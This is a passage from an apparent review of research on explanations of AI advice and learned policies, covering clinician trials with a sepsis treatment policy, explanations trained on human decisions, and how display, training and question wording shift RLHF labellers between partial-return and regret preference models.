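Feedback is easier to provide where the outcome is soon visible. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI's recommended settings. They had up to five attempts per egg and saw the result of each. Explanations of which settings to change, and within what range, led to more well-cooked eggs in fewer attempts. The format of the explanation (chart, rules or text) made no difference. These results fit the idea that explanations work better with feedback, but the study does not test it because everyone received feedback. People could also use the explanation to adjust the settings, not just to accept or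 reject the advice.

The decisions in all these experiments are simpler than most real ones. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent studies, argues that the field largely neglects realistic settings. It also finds that people's engagement affects their reliance on AI advice but has drawbacks.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

If ratings are a poor guide, developers could train explanations directly on whether people decide correctly. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for a task in which people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The task did not involve judging an agent or its advice.

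The human texts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarized each one, then wrote a new post of the same length from the summary. The explanations were short lists of things to look for, such as a type of phrase, sometimes with an example from the text. They never included a verdict.

Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers about whether a text was written by AI. The volunteers saw explanations written by three leading language models and were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a simulator, made up of five small neural networks, to predict how likely people are to answer "AI" given a text and an explanation. The simulator identified the more helpful of two explanations of the same text 64% of the time across all pairs, and 72% of the time when the explanations had led to accuracies at least 25 percentage points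 apart.

The simulator then supplied the reward for training another language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations:

reward = log P(a person answers correctly, given the text and the explanation)

The logarithm most heavily penalises explanations that would leave nearly everyone with the wrong answer. Shu and colleagues also subtracted small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. For each text, the model wrote eight explanations and learned to favour those that scored higher than the others.

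For comparison, they tested five other ways of producing explanations with the same model:

- asking it for an explanation without further training
- giving it examples of explanations that had worked well or badly
- rewarding it for classifying the text correctly itself
- training it on 18,891 human preferences between explanations
- repeating the new method with decisions simulated by a language model in place of human ones

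The researchers randomly assigned 1,277 people either to one of these five conditions, to the new explanations, or to the text alone. Together they made 14,789 decisions about texts that had not been used in training. The percentages below are estimates that adjust for differences between people and between texts.

| | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
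| The five other kinds of explanation | 51.2–55.2% | 59.9–63.3% | below 50% |
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The gap was widest for AI-written texts. The other explanations mostly pointed to signs of a human author, regardless of who wrote the text. In one AI-written post, someone is "pumped" about a new job but also nervous. An explanation can point to the informal emotional words, which suggest a person, or to the neat balance between the two feelings, which suggests an AI. As judged by GPT-5.4, the new explanations pointed towards an AI for 81.4% of AI-written texts, while none of the other methods' explanations did so for more than 40%.

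Training on human preferences therefore did not produce explanations that helped people decide much better. A language model used to simulate people was also a poor guide to what they would find helpful. It was right 76.4% of the time with the original explanations, whereas real people had done little better than chance with them. Even so, training on its decisions gave the best result of the five alternatives, 55.2%.

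The method also worked in a second task, in which people read speeches from the US Congress and guessed the speaker's party. Accuracy was 61.7% with the new explanations, 50.7% with the speech alone and 51.2% with explanations from a model that had only seen examples of good and bad ones.

These gains are much larger than the average in Haag's meta-analysis would suggest, but they do not show that people learned when to doubt an explanation. The new explanations may steer readers towards the answer the model has in effect chosen, which helps as long as the model is usually right. To test this, researchers would have to look separately at the texts where the cues point to the wrong answer. The reward also does not measure faithfulness, since a cue earns credit for moving people to the right answer whether or not the model relied on it. At 63.8%, people were still less accurate than the language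 model had been in their place.

Developers could try the same approach with learned policies, rewarding explanations that lead operators to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The results would depend heavily on the mix of good and bad recommendations. Half of Shu and colleagues' texts were AI-written, so explanations that pushed everyone towards one answer would have scored only 50%. If a delivery vehicle is right on 95 trips out of 100, explanations that persuade operators to accept everything would score 95%, and training would reward better explanations only slightly more.

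## Explaining policies to doctors, operators and other experts

Most participants in the experiments described so far could judge an agent only by the researchers' material. Doctors and power grid operators can also compare its advice with what they would have done themselves. In two experiments with intensive-care clinicians, adding an explanation to a learned policy's advice had no measurable further effect on treatment, although in one it made the advice seem more useful.

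### A policy for treating sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They usually start with at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and add vasopressors if that fails. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, notes that the right balance between the two is still in dispute.

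Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for a better treatment policy. Their system, the AI Clinician, learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions, each divided into four-hour steps. They grouped patients in similar condition into 750 states, and combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor to get 25 possible actions. The system received a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when a patient died.

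The resulting policy is a table with one action per state, so anyone can look up what it recommends. On average, it recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give. In a separate set of records from 128 hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

It is much harder to find out whether these recommendations are right. A patient who dies after one treatment might also have died after the other, and giving patients an untested treatment policy would be dangerous. Komorowski and colleagues therefore estimated the policy's value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way:

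estimated value = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the outcome for patient i, from −100 for death to +100 for survival. The weight wᵢ is higher the more closely the doctors' treatment matched the policy. The estimate was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

Such an estimate can depend on very few patients. Suppose only ten of 1,000 patients received the treatment the policy would have given, and nine of them survived. If the other patients have zero weight, the estimate is (9 − 1) × 100 / 10 = 80. One more death among the ten would reduce it to 60.

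Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. The recommendations may be good, but doctors may also give unusual doses to patients who are unusually ill, and those patients are more likely to die whatever the treatment. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) traces the problem to how poorly researchers understand sepsis, which also makes it hard to score treatments during training.

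### What explanations added to the advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor read patient records on a computer and prescribed both drugs for the next hour in 12 cases. In some cases they saw only the records. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the recommended doses with an explanation. The researchers then compared prescriptions for the same patients.

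| What doctors saw besides the records | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. They include differences in either direction, so ordinary variation between doctors probably accounts for part of them. Adding the explanation made no substantial difference.

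The explanation listed the five measurements closest to the average for the patient's state. This showed why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the policy recommended a particular dose for the group. A doctor could not tell from the list, even if it were accurate, why this patient should get vasopressors before more fluid.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons for the result. The plain recommendation may already have had as much influence as any advice could, and some doctors thought the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

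In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from hospital records. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and chose cases where it disagreed with common practice. For each of the two drugs, the clinicians decided whether to increase it, reduce it or leave it unchanged. They received no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most affected the patient's grouping. For the fourth, they saw a different chart, which compared five possible treatments.

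On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The clinicians all saw the formats in the same order, so some of these increases may come from growing used to the system. The chart of treatments did not significantly improve either rating, and clinicians found cases with this chart significantly harder than cases without advice.

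Clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time in all three formats, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. The study included so few decisions that it could have missed a moderate effect.

The recordings showed that 12 of the 24 clinicians negotiated with the advice, Sivaraman and colleagues' term for accepting some parts of a recommendation but not others. For example, one agreed with giving both drugs but would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Seven ignored the advice throughout, three accepted or rejected it case by case, and two always accepted at least part of it. These patterns did not appear to depend on seniority.

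Clinicians judged the advice by their training and by what they could have learned at the bedside. Eleven wanted to get more information from the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Eight expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines. "We never jump straight to vasopressors", one said. But a system that only repeated the guidelines could not improve on them, so clinicians are most likely to dismiss the recommendations that might add most.

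### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Explanations could still be useful if they helped doctors catch dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Thirty-eight doctors each examined six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers invented the recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe, with far too much or too little of a drug.

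Every recommendation came with four explanations. One described in words how much higher the Q-value of the recommended treatment was than those of the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples.

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out, so they would let through about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations and stop about 44 of 152 safe ones. The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion.

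Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Overall, doctors asked more often after unsafe advice (57%) than after safe advice (36%). The nurse also tried to talk each doctor out of their decision on one unsafe recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, had intended to stop the recommendation but then allowed it.

Everyone saw the explanations, so these results cannot show whether the explanations helped. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence by tracking the gaze of 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, not a significant difference.

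The researchers found no sign that explanations protected doctors from unsafe advice, but they acknowledge having too few participants to detect a difference. Looks at the explanations rose by 25%, compared with 37% for the screen as a whole, so a larger study might well find an effect. Eye movements also do not show what a doctor concluded from an explanation. As in the prescribing study, ratings predicted behaviour poorly, since doctors did not look more at the explanations they called useful.

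The doctors also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they could probably recognise an extreme recommendation without checking again. A dose that was wrong but within the usual range would be a harder test.

### When explanations slow skilled people down

Explanations may be more of a burden when people have to act while they read. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this in Minecraft, where a computer-controlled helper gathered materials for a house. The researchers wrote the helper's policy by hand as small decision trees rather than training it. They showed people either a short phrase about what the helper was doing or the trees themselves.

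In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions when it paused. Both explanations helped them understand the helper's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, as fast as they could. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built it alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the display also included the helper's guesses about what the experts were doing.

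The trees thus helped people who only had to watch, but not people who also had to build. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative helper, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped. Participants still rated the helper with the trees as more intelligent than the one without explanations, and experts and novices did not clearly differ in such ratings. The experts were young people skilled at a game, and the researchers separated them from the novices only after seeing two clusters in the data. The result is a reason to test experts separately, but it is weak evidence about doctors or pilots.

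In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) ran a similar test with a learned policy. Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, prepared soup with an agent in the cooking game Overcooked. One part of the policy picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. The agent announced its current subtask in text or speech, or gave no explanation.

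People who got explanations averaged 114 points and those who did not averaged 125, but the difference was not significant. The group with explanations improved faster over the four rounds, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6. That difference was not significant either, and the group may only have been catching up after a slower start.

The clearest effect was on how strong a bond people felt with the agent. On a seven-point scale, those who heard spoken explanations averaged 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read text and 4.7 for those who got no explanation. Only ten people were in the speech group, but the effect remained significant after correction for the 13 scales tested.

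Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that people took the spoken announcements as promises. The policy chooses its subtask again at every step, so it can announce one and switch to another a moment later. One participant who read the text noticed in the last two rounds that the agent often announced one task and then did another. The announcements accurately reported the policy's choice at that moment, but a teammate needs to know what the agent will be doing several seconds later.

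### Controllers and grid operators

Some research on professional operators has only reached the design stage. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. They measured how strongly a small change in each input would affect the agent's highest Q-value, and showed the results as bars. When the aircraft was near the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the highest, which they interpret as a focus on safety.

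That interpretation is doubtful, because the zone was always in the middle of the map. The agent never had to learn to respond to a different position, so a high bar for the coordinates is poor evidence that it was using them to avoid the zone. A better test would be to move the zone and watch how the aircraft responds. Mehmeti and colleagues report no trial with controllers.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant for electricity grid operators that recommends a learned agent's actions and projects their effect on the grid in under three seconds. The operator then confirms the best action. Operators can compare the projection with the limits of the power lines, whereas doctors have no comparably reliable projection of how an individual patient will respond to a drug. The value of this check depends on the simulator's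 accuracy, and *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) recommends that an assistant warn the operator when the grid model or the weather forecast is uncertain. It also recommends detailed reports on what happened after each action, because operators often get little feedback on their decisions.

An operator has no time for such checks when an emergency develops faster than people can react. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) proposes learned policies for some of these emergencies. Explanations could help investigators afterwards, but not the operator during the emergency.

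### What experts use as a check

The doctors' own knowledge seems to be the main reason explanations had so little effect. They usually had a treatment in mind and judged the advice against it. This works well for catching extreme errors, but doctors cannot use it to tell whether an unfamiliar recommendation is a mistake or an improvement.

Lack of time is a less convincing reason in these studies. Doctors in the prescribing experiment took about 80 seconds per case with or without explanations, and were under no time pressure in the simulation. Time may matter much more on a real ward.

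Many doctors say they want evidence that the advice works. In the prescribing study, they rated randomised trials as significantly more important than observational evidence. Several of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants said they would decide whether to trust such a system from published research before using it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves already had comparable evidence, because the program plays better than any human. But the doctors were only stating preferences, and the same line of research found that doctors' ratings did not match their behaviour. Researchers could test whether trial evidence matters to doctors in practice by giving them the same advice from systems with different trial results.

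Researchers should not apply results from lay participants to experts when the explanation supplied knowledge that experts already have. An explanation of a Pacman agent can teach lay people which objects matter to it, which they could not have known, but a doctor already knows that blood pressure matters in sepsis. A format that helps beginners may also distract skilled users. Studies that record only whether people accept or reject advice will miss much of what clinicians do with it.

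Professional training may also fail to prevent over-reliance. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Those doctors were experts in medicine but not in dermatology, so researchers need to test people on the decisions they make at work.

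## Helping labellers compare two behaviours

Doctors and grid operators decide whether to follow a policy's advice, whereas labellers' answers determine the reward used to train the next policy. Researchers can change these answers by showing extra information, training the labellers or rewording the question. The new answers often fit the algorithm's assumptions better, but the reward it learns from them does not always improve.

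### Partial return and regret

The usual preference model scores a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in that segment. Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how much reward the segment gives up compared with the best possible behaviour:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Here V is a state's value under the best possible policy. V(start) is the most the vehicle could have earned from the start, and the sum in brackets is the most it can still earn in total after driving the segment. If every move was the best available, the regret is 0. Since lower regret is better, the preference model becomes

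P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose the delivery vehicle starts five moves from the goal. Unlike in the earlier examples, a coin disappears once the vehicle collects it. In three moves, path A collects two coins and ends eight moves from the goal, while path B heads straight for the goal and ends two moves away.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
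| Value of the end state | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible total | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

If people judge by partial return, the probability that they prefer A is logistic(2), or 0.88. If they judge by regret, it is logistic(−4), or 0.02.

The algorithm therefore learns very different things from the same label, depending on whether it assumes regret or partial return. If the labeller picks B, an algorithm that assumes regret correctly learns that two coins are worth less than six extra moves. An algorithm that assumes partial return looks only at what happened within the two paths. Both have three moves, so they differ only in coins, and it wrongly learns that coins are bad. If the labeller picks A, the partial-return algorithm correctly learns that coins are good, while the regret algorithm wrongly learns that a coin is worth more than three moves.

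With partial return, the algorithm also cannot learn the reward for a move from this pair. If the reward for every move were 1 instead of −1, the partial returns would be 5 and 3, and the difference would still be 2. But the best policy would then be to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, labels based on regret are enough to find the best policy, while labels based on partial return may not be. In their experiment, they had to collect extra comparisons in which one path ended early. Without these, the rewards learned under partial return led to worse driving than random moves.

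### Which model fits people better

To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards of the delivery game and collected 1,812 labels. They scored each model by its average −log P(the choice the person made). The scores were 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for that choice. Regret described people's choices better than partial return did, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

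That is not surprising, since judging by regret requires knowing the best route, which is hard to find in this game. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with sets of about 90 labels or fewer, but both models always did with about 180 or more.

The usual method works well in many applications even though it assumes partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the scores it learns are advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), or each move's regret with the sign reversed. If path A's coins are on its first two cells, its three moves have advantages of −1, −1 and −2, while path B's moves all have advantages of 0. A policy trained on these scores as if they were rewards still chooses the best moves, because the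 best move in every state scores 0 and all the others score less.

However, learned scores contain errors. If the scores around some loop of streets add up to more than 0, the policy will circle it forever and never deliver. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the policy will try to end the task even when it should keep going. The mistaken assumption is often harmless, but because of these errors a designer cannot count on that.

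### Displaying the score

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues kept the preference model unchanged and tried to change how people label. They ran five experiments with grid games. Participants first learned the game's rewards, partly by playing it, so the researchers knew which reward the labels should reflect. The learning algorithm received only the labels.

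In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return while they compared paths. Another 43 saw each path's regret, described as an "opportunity cost", along with the best possible scores used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the paths. Nobody told the first two groups to use the figures.

People who saw partial returns favoured the path with the higher partial return in 75.3% of their labels, compared with 48.6% in the control group. People who saw regrets favoured the path with the lower regret in 75.8% of their labels, compared with 55.9% in the control group. Both differences were significant.

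To test the learned rewards, the researchers divided each group's labels into equal-sized sets and fitted a reward to each set. They then computed the best policy for each reward and counted how often it drove near-optimally in the real game. Labels from both groups that saw a figure led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did, except on the largest sets, where the partial-return group's labels only matched the control group's.

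The groups labelled different sets of pairs, though. In more than 40% of the pairs shown to the groups with figures, one path ended early, compared with 21% in the control group. Many of these pairs are easy to judge, because one path reaches the goal or hits a sheep. They are also the pairs an algorithm needs to learn the penalty for a move under partial return. This difference may therefore explain part of the improvement in both the labels and the learned reward.

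The display was also only a test of whether people can be influenced. Calculating its figures requires the true reward, and a designer who already knew that would not need labels.

### Training people to follow a rule

The other experiments used methods that could be used in practice. In the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to judge by partial return and ten to judge by regret. Another ten received no such training. Each group labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person.

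The trained groups learned to calculate the figure for several paths and labelled six practice pairs. They then heard the rule, saw a worked example, and labelled six more pairs with feedback. Finally, they heard what not to do and labelled a last six pairs. For example, the group trained on partial return learned to ignore whether a path looked likely to lead to a higher score later. During the real labelling, the researchers asked this group which path had the highest "score so far", the regret group which had the highest "biggest possible final score", and the control group which path they preferred.

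Both kinds of training brought the labels significantly closer to the intended model. Training on regret also led to near-optimal driving more often, but training on partial return led to a worse learned reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the randomly generated paths included too few useful pairs in which one path ended early at the goal. They added 50 such pairs, labelled by a program that followed partial return exactly. The rewards learned under partial return improved for all three groups, which supports this explanation. People had followed the rule, but the pairs they were shown contained too little information for an algorithm that assumed that rule.

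The small groups may also have differed in ways other than training. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, then recruited replacements. They excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game. The researchers argue that better understanding cannot explain all their results, because it would have made the regret group's labels fit both models best, which did not happen.

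### Using the rule in a new game

Designers do not know the true reward of the task they care about, so they would have to train people on one task and collect labels on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this approach by repeating the training in the delivery game and then introducing a new game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. Each move subtracts 5 from the reward, or 15 in an asteroid field, and each gold nugget adds 3.

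In the new game, people trained on partial return followed that rule in 86.3% of their labels, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training on regret made almost no difference, with 72.6% of labels following the regret rule, compared with 72.9% in the control group.

The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a harder rule and then a second game. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, and the partial return group rated it at 1.2. The difference was significant, but 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The regret group also felt less able to work out the figure they had learned. Another explanation the researchers mention is that people already tend to judge by regret, so training had less room to change their labels.

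Even so, the learned reward was better after both kinds of training than in the control group. This is puzzling for regret, because the labels didn't fit the model any better. The training may have removed a few especially misleading mistakes, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is much cheaper than training. In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked three groups of nine people one of these questions:

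- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

The question about immediate outcomes moved labels significantly towards partial return, while the question about decision-making had no significant effect. With either question, the learned rewards were better than with the control question.

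The last experiment added chance by making a vehicle that entered a tunnel come out of another one at random. Far from the goal, entering a tunnel is a good decision, but it can still turn out badly. To avoid penalising a good decision for bad luck, Knox and colleagues calculate regret by adding up V(s) − Q(s, a) over the moves when outcomes are random. Another model, change in expected return, uses where the vehicle actually ended up, so luck affects its result.

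Ten people answered the question about decision-making, ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", and ten answered the control question. The researchers meant the question about starting to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. It moved labels significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards change in expected return. Designers therefore have to test the wording of a question, because people may not take it as intended.

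### Better labels and better rewards

The table shows the share of labels that agreed with the intended model, and how the learned reward compared with the control group's.

| Intervention and intended model | Control | Intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed: partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Figures displayed: regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training: partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
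| Training: regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game: partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game: regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question: partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question: regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, with chance: change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, with chance: regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

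The training on partial return made labels agree more with the model but did not improve the learned reward, so greater agreement does not guarantee a better reward. The reward can also improve when agreement does not. The paper's conclusion says that all the training improved the learned reward, which overlooks the result for partial return.

The evidence about rewards is weaker than the evidence about labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the rewards by looking at graphs, without a significance test, and most groups had only nine or ten people. Their tests on the labels probably overstate how certain the differences are, because they treated each label as a separate observation even though each person gave about 50.

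In the four experiments that compared the two models directly, the control group's labels agreed more with regret than with partial return. Designers could therefore assume that labellers judge by regret, and not try to change how they judge. But calculating regret requires finding the best policy for each reward the algorithm considers, which is difficult in complex tasks. Persuading people to judge by partial return avoids that calculation, but it also discards what they know about where a path leads.

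### Whether the preferences themselves change

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. This is plausible in their experiments, since the researchers supplied the reward and tested whether people understood it. Someone who switches from path B to path A after hearing "immediate outcomes" has probably not changed their mind about what a coin is worth.

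But this also makes the claim easy to satisfy. The participants had no stake in where the vehicle went and received a fixed payment, so they had few preferences of their own to change. After the training, the researchers were asking people which path had the higher figure rather than which they preferred. People trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while people trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Some of the partial-return group were apparently labelling against their own judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional labellers follow their instructions or their own values.

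For many real tasks, labellers may have no fixed reward in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In a well-known example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. If a preference forms while someone reads the question, the wording helps to create it.

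Ghafouri and colleagues do not think this applies to every label. They expect preferences to be stable when one option is clearly better, and unstable when the question is unfamiliar or involves values. In ratings of harmfulness, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The delivery game is closer to the first case. Judging how near a robot may come to a person before it feels intrusive is closer to the second, and asking about "decision-making" there might change what people want as well as what they report.

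Researchers could test the claim that training changes only how people express a preference by training one group on regret and another on partial return, then comparing the rewards learned from their labels. If the claim is true, the rewards should be roughly the same, as long as the algorithm uses the matching model for each group and the pairs contain enough information for both models. Researchers could also ask people the neutral question again a week later to see whether the training still affects their answers.

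### Naming what the robot is unsure about

The experiments so far changed how people weigh what happens inside a path against what comes after it. A display can also direct labellers' attention to one feature of the behaviour, such as how close a robot arm comes to a laptop.

People who teach a robot by demonstration often neglect some features. Someone showing it how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or not paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect such features by comparing how much they vary between demonstrations with how much they vary in simulated movements that either control or ignore them. They also use a language model to rule out features that don't matter, such as the distance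 to an apple. The robot then names the uncertain features and asks for more demonstrations. People gave more informative demonstrations after hearing which feature was in doubt than after watching the robot's behaviour or getting no guidance.

New demonstrations require more work from someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), instead has the robot show two movements and ask which is better. Using its diagnosis, the robot discards its estimate for the neglected feature but keeps what it learned about the well-taught ones. It then picks the comparison whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually one where the movements differ in the neglected feature. It also names that feature and asks the labeller to focus on it.

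The algorithm has to allow for this instruction when it interprets the answers. Merker and colleagues therefore add attention to the preference model:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))), added up over all features i

Here φᵢ(A) is the total amount of feature i along path A, and wᵢ is that feature's weight in the reward. The new factor, βᵢ, is how much attention the labeller pays to the feature. The algorithm assumes equal attention to all features unless the labeller is given an instruction, in which case it sets βᵢ to 0 for every feature the robot did not name.

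Suppose path A scores 2 higher than path B for distance from the laptop but 3 lower for keeping the cup upright, and both features have a weight of 1. A labeller who considers both features prefers A with probability logistic(2 − 3), or 0.27. One who considers only distance from the laptop prefers A with probability logistic(2), or 0.88. If the algorithm assumed that this second labeller had considered both features, it would wrongly infer that keeping the cup upright hardly matters to them.

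### Testing the guidance on people

Merker and colleagues tested both parts of the method on 12 people, using simulated videos of the coffee task. They told everyone to prefer movements that kept the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and a person. The robot started either with its ordinary estimate from the demonstrations or with the corrected one, and either named the neglected feature or did not. Each participant tried all four combinations, making ten comparisons in each with the laptop as the neglected feature and ten with the person.

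The researchers then used the learned reward to choose the best movements from a test set and scored these by the true reward. Both parts of the method significantly improved the score (p < 0.001 for each). Compared with using neither, naming the feature gave an average gain of 1.55 times the standard deviation of the participants' individual gains. The corrected estimate gave a gain of 1.36 standard deviations, which was not significantly different, and using both gave 5.84. Naming the feature helped significantly more when the robot also asked about pairs in which that feature was likely to differ (p = 0.002 for the interaction).

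Naming the feature also reduced people's workload, which averaged about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100 with the explanation and 25 without it. They understood the purpose of the comparisons better and found them easier, but did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. Their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly either. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred balancing all the features.

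These results depend on the robot naming the right feature. For this study, Merker and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a program that ignored either the laptop or the person, and they gave the robot the correct diagnosis instead of using their detection method. The study therefore shows what a correct explanation can achieve. In their simulations, which did use the detection method, the robot sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded a good estimate and performed worse until it had enough answers to replace it.

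### When guidance starts to hurt

When the demonstrations in the simulations had neglected one feature, guiding people by naming it helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after more comparisons. Guided answers contain information only about the named feature, while the algorithm also has to learn how much that feature matters compared with the rest.

The problem arises because the method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. Suppose the robot has learned from demonstrations that keeping the cup upright has a weight of 0.8. If guided answers then raise the laptop's weight from 0 to 0.9, the cup's weight can be at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The robot would keep well away from the laptop but carry the cup less carefully, although nobody had said that the cup mattered less.

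In the simulations, naming the feature without correcting the robot's starting estimate eventually did worse than giving no explanation, but in the user study it did better. One likely reason is that the simulated labellers paid equal attention to every feature unless the robot told them otherwise, which real people probably can't do. Naming a feature could therefore only take information away from the simulated labellers, while it could help real people notice something they had missed. The user study also ended after ten comparisons per task, so it cannot show whether guidance would eventually have made real people's answers worse too.

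### What a designer has to decide

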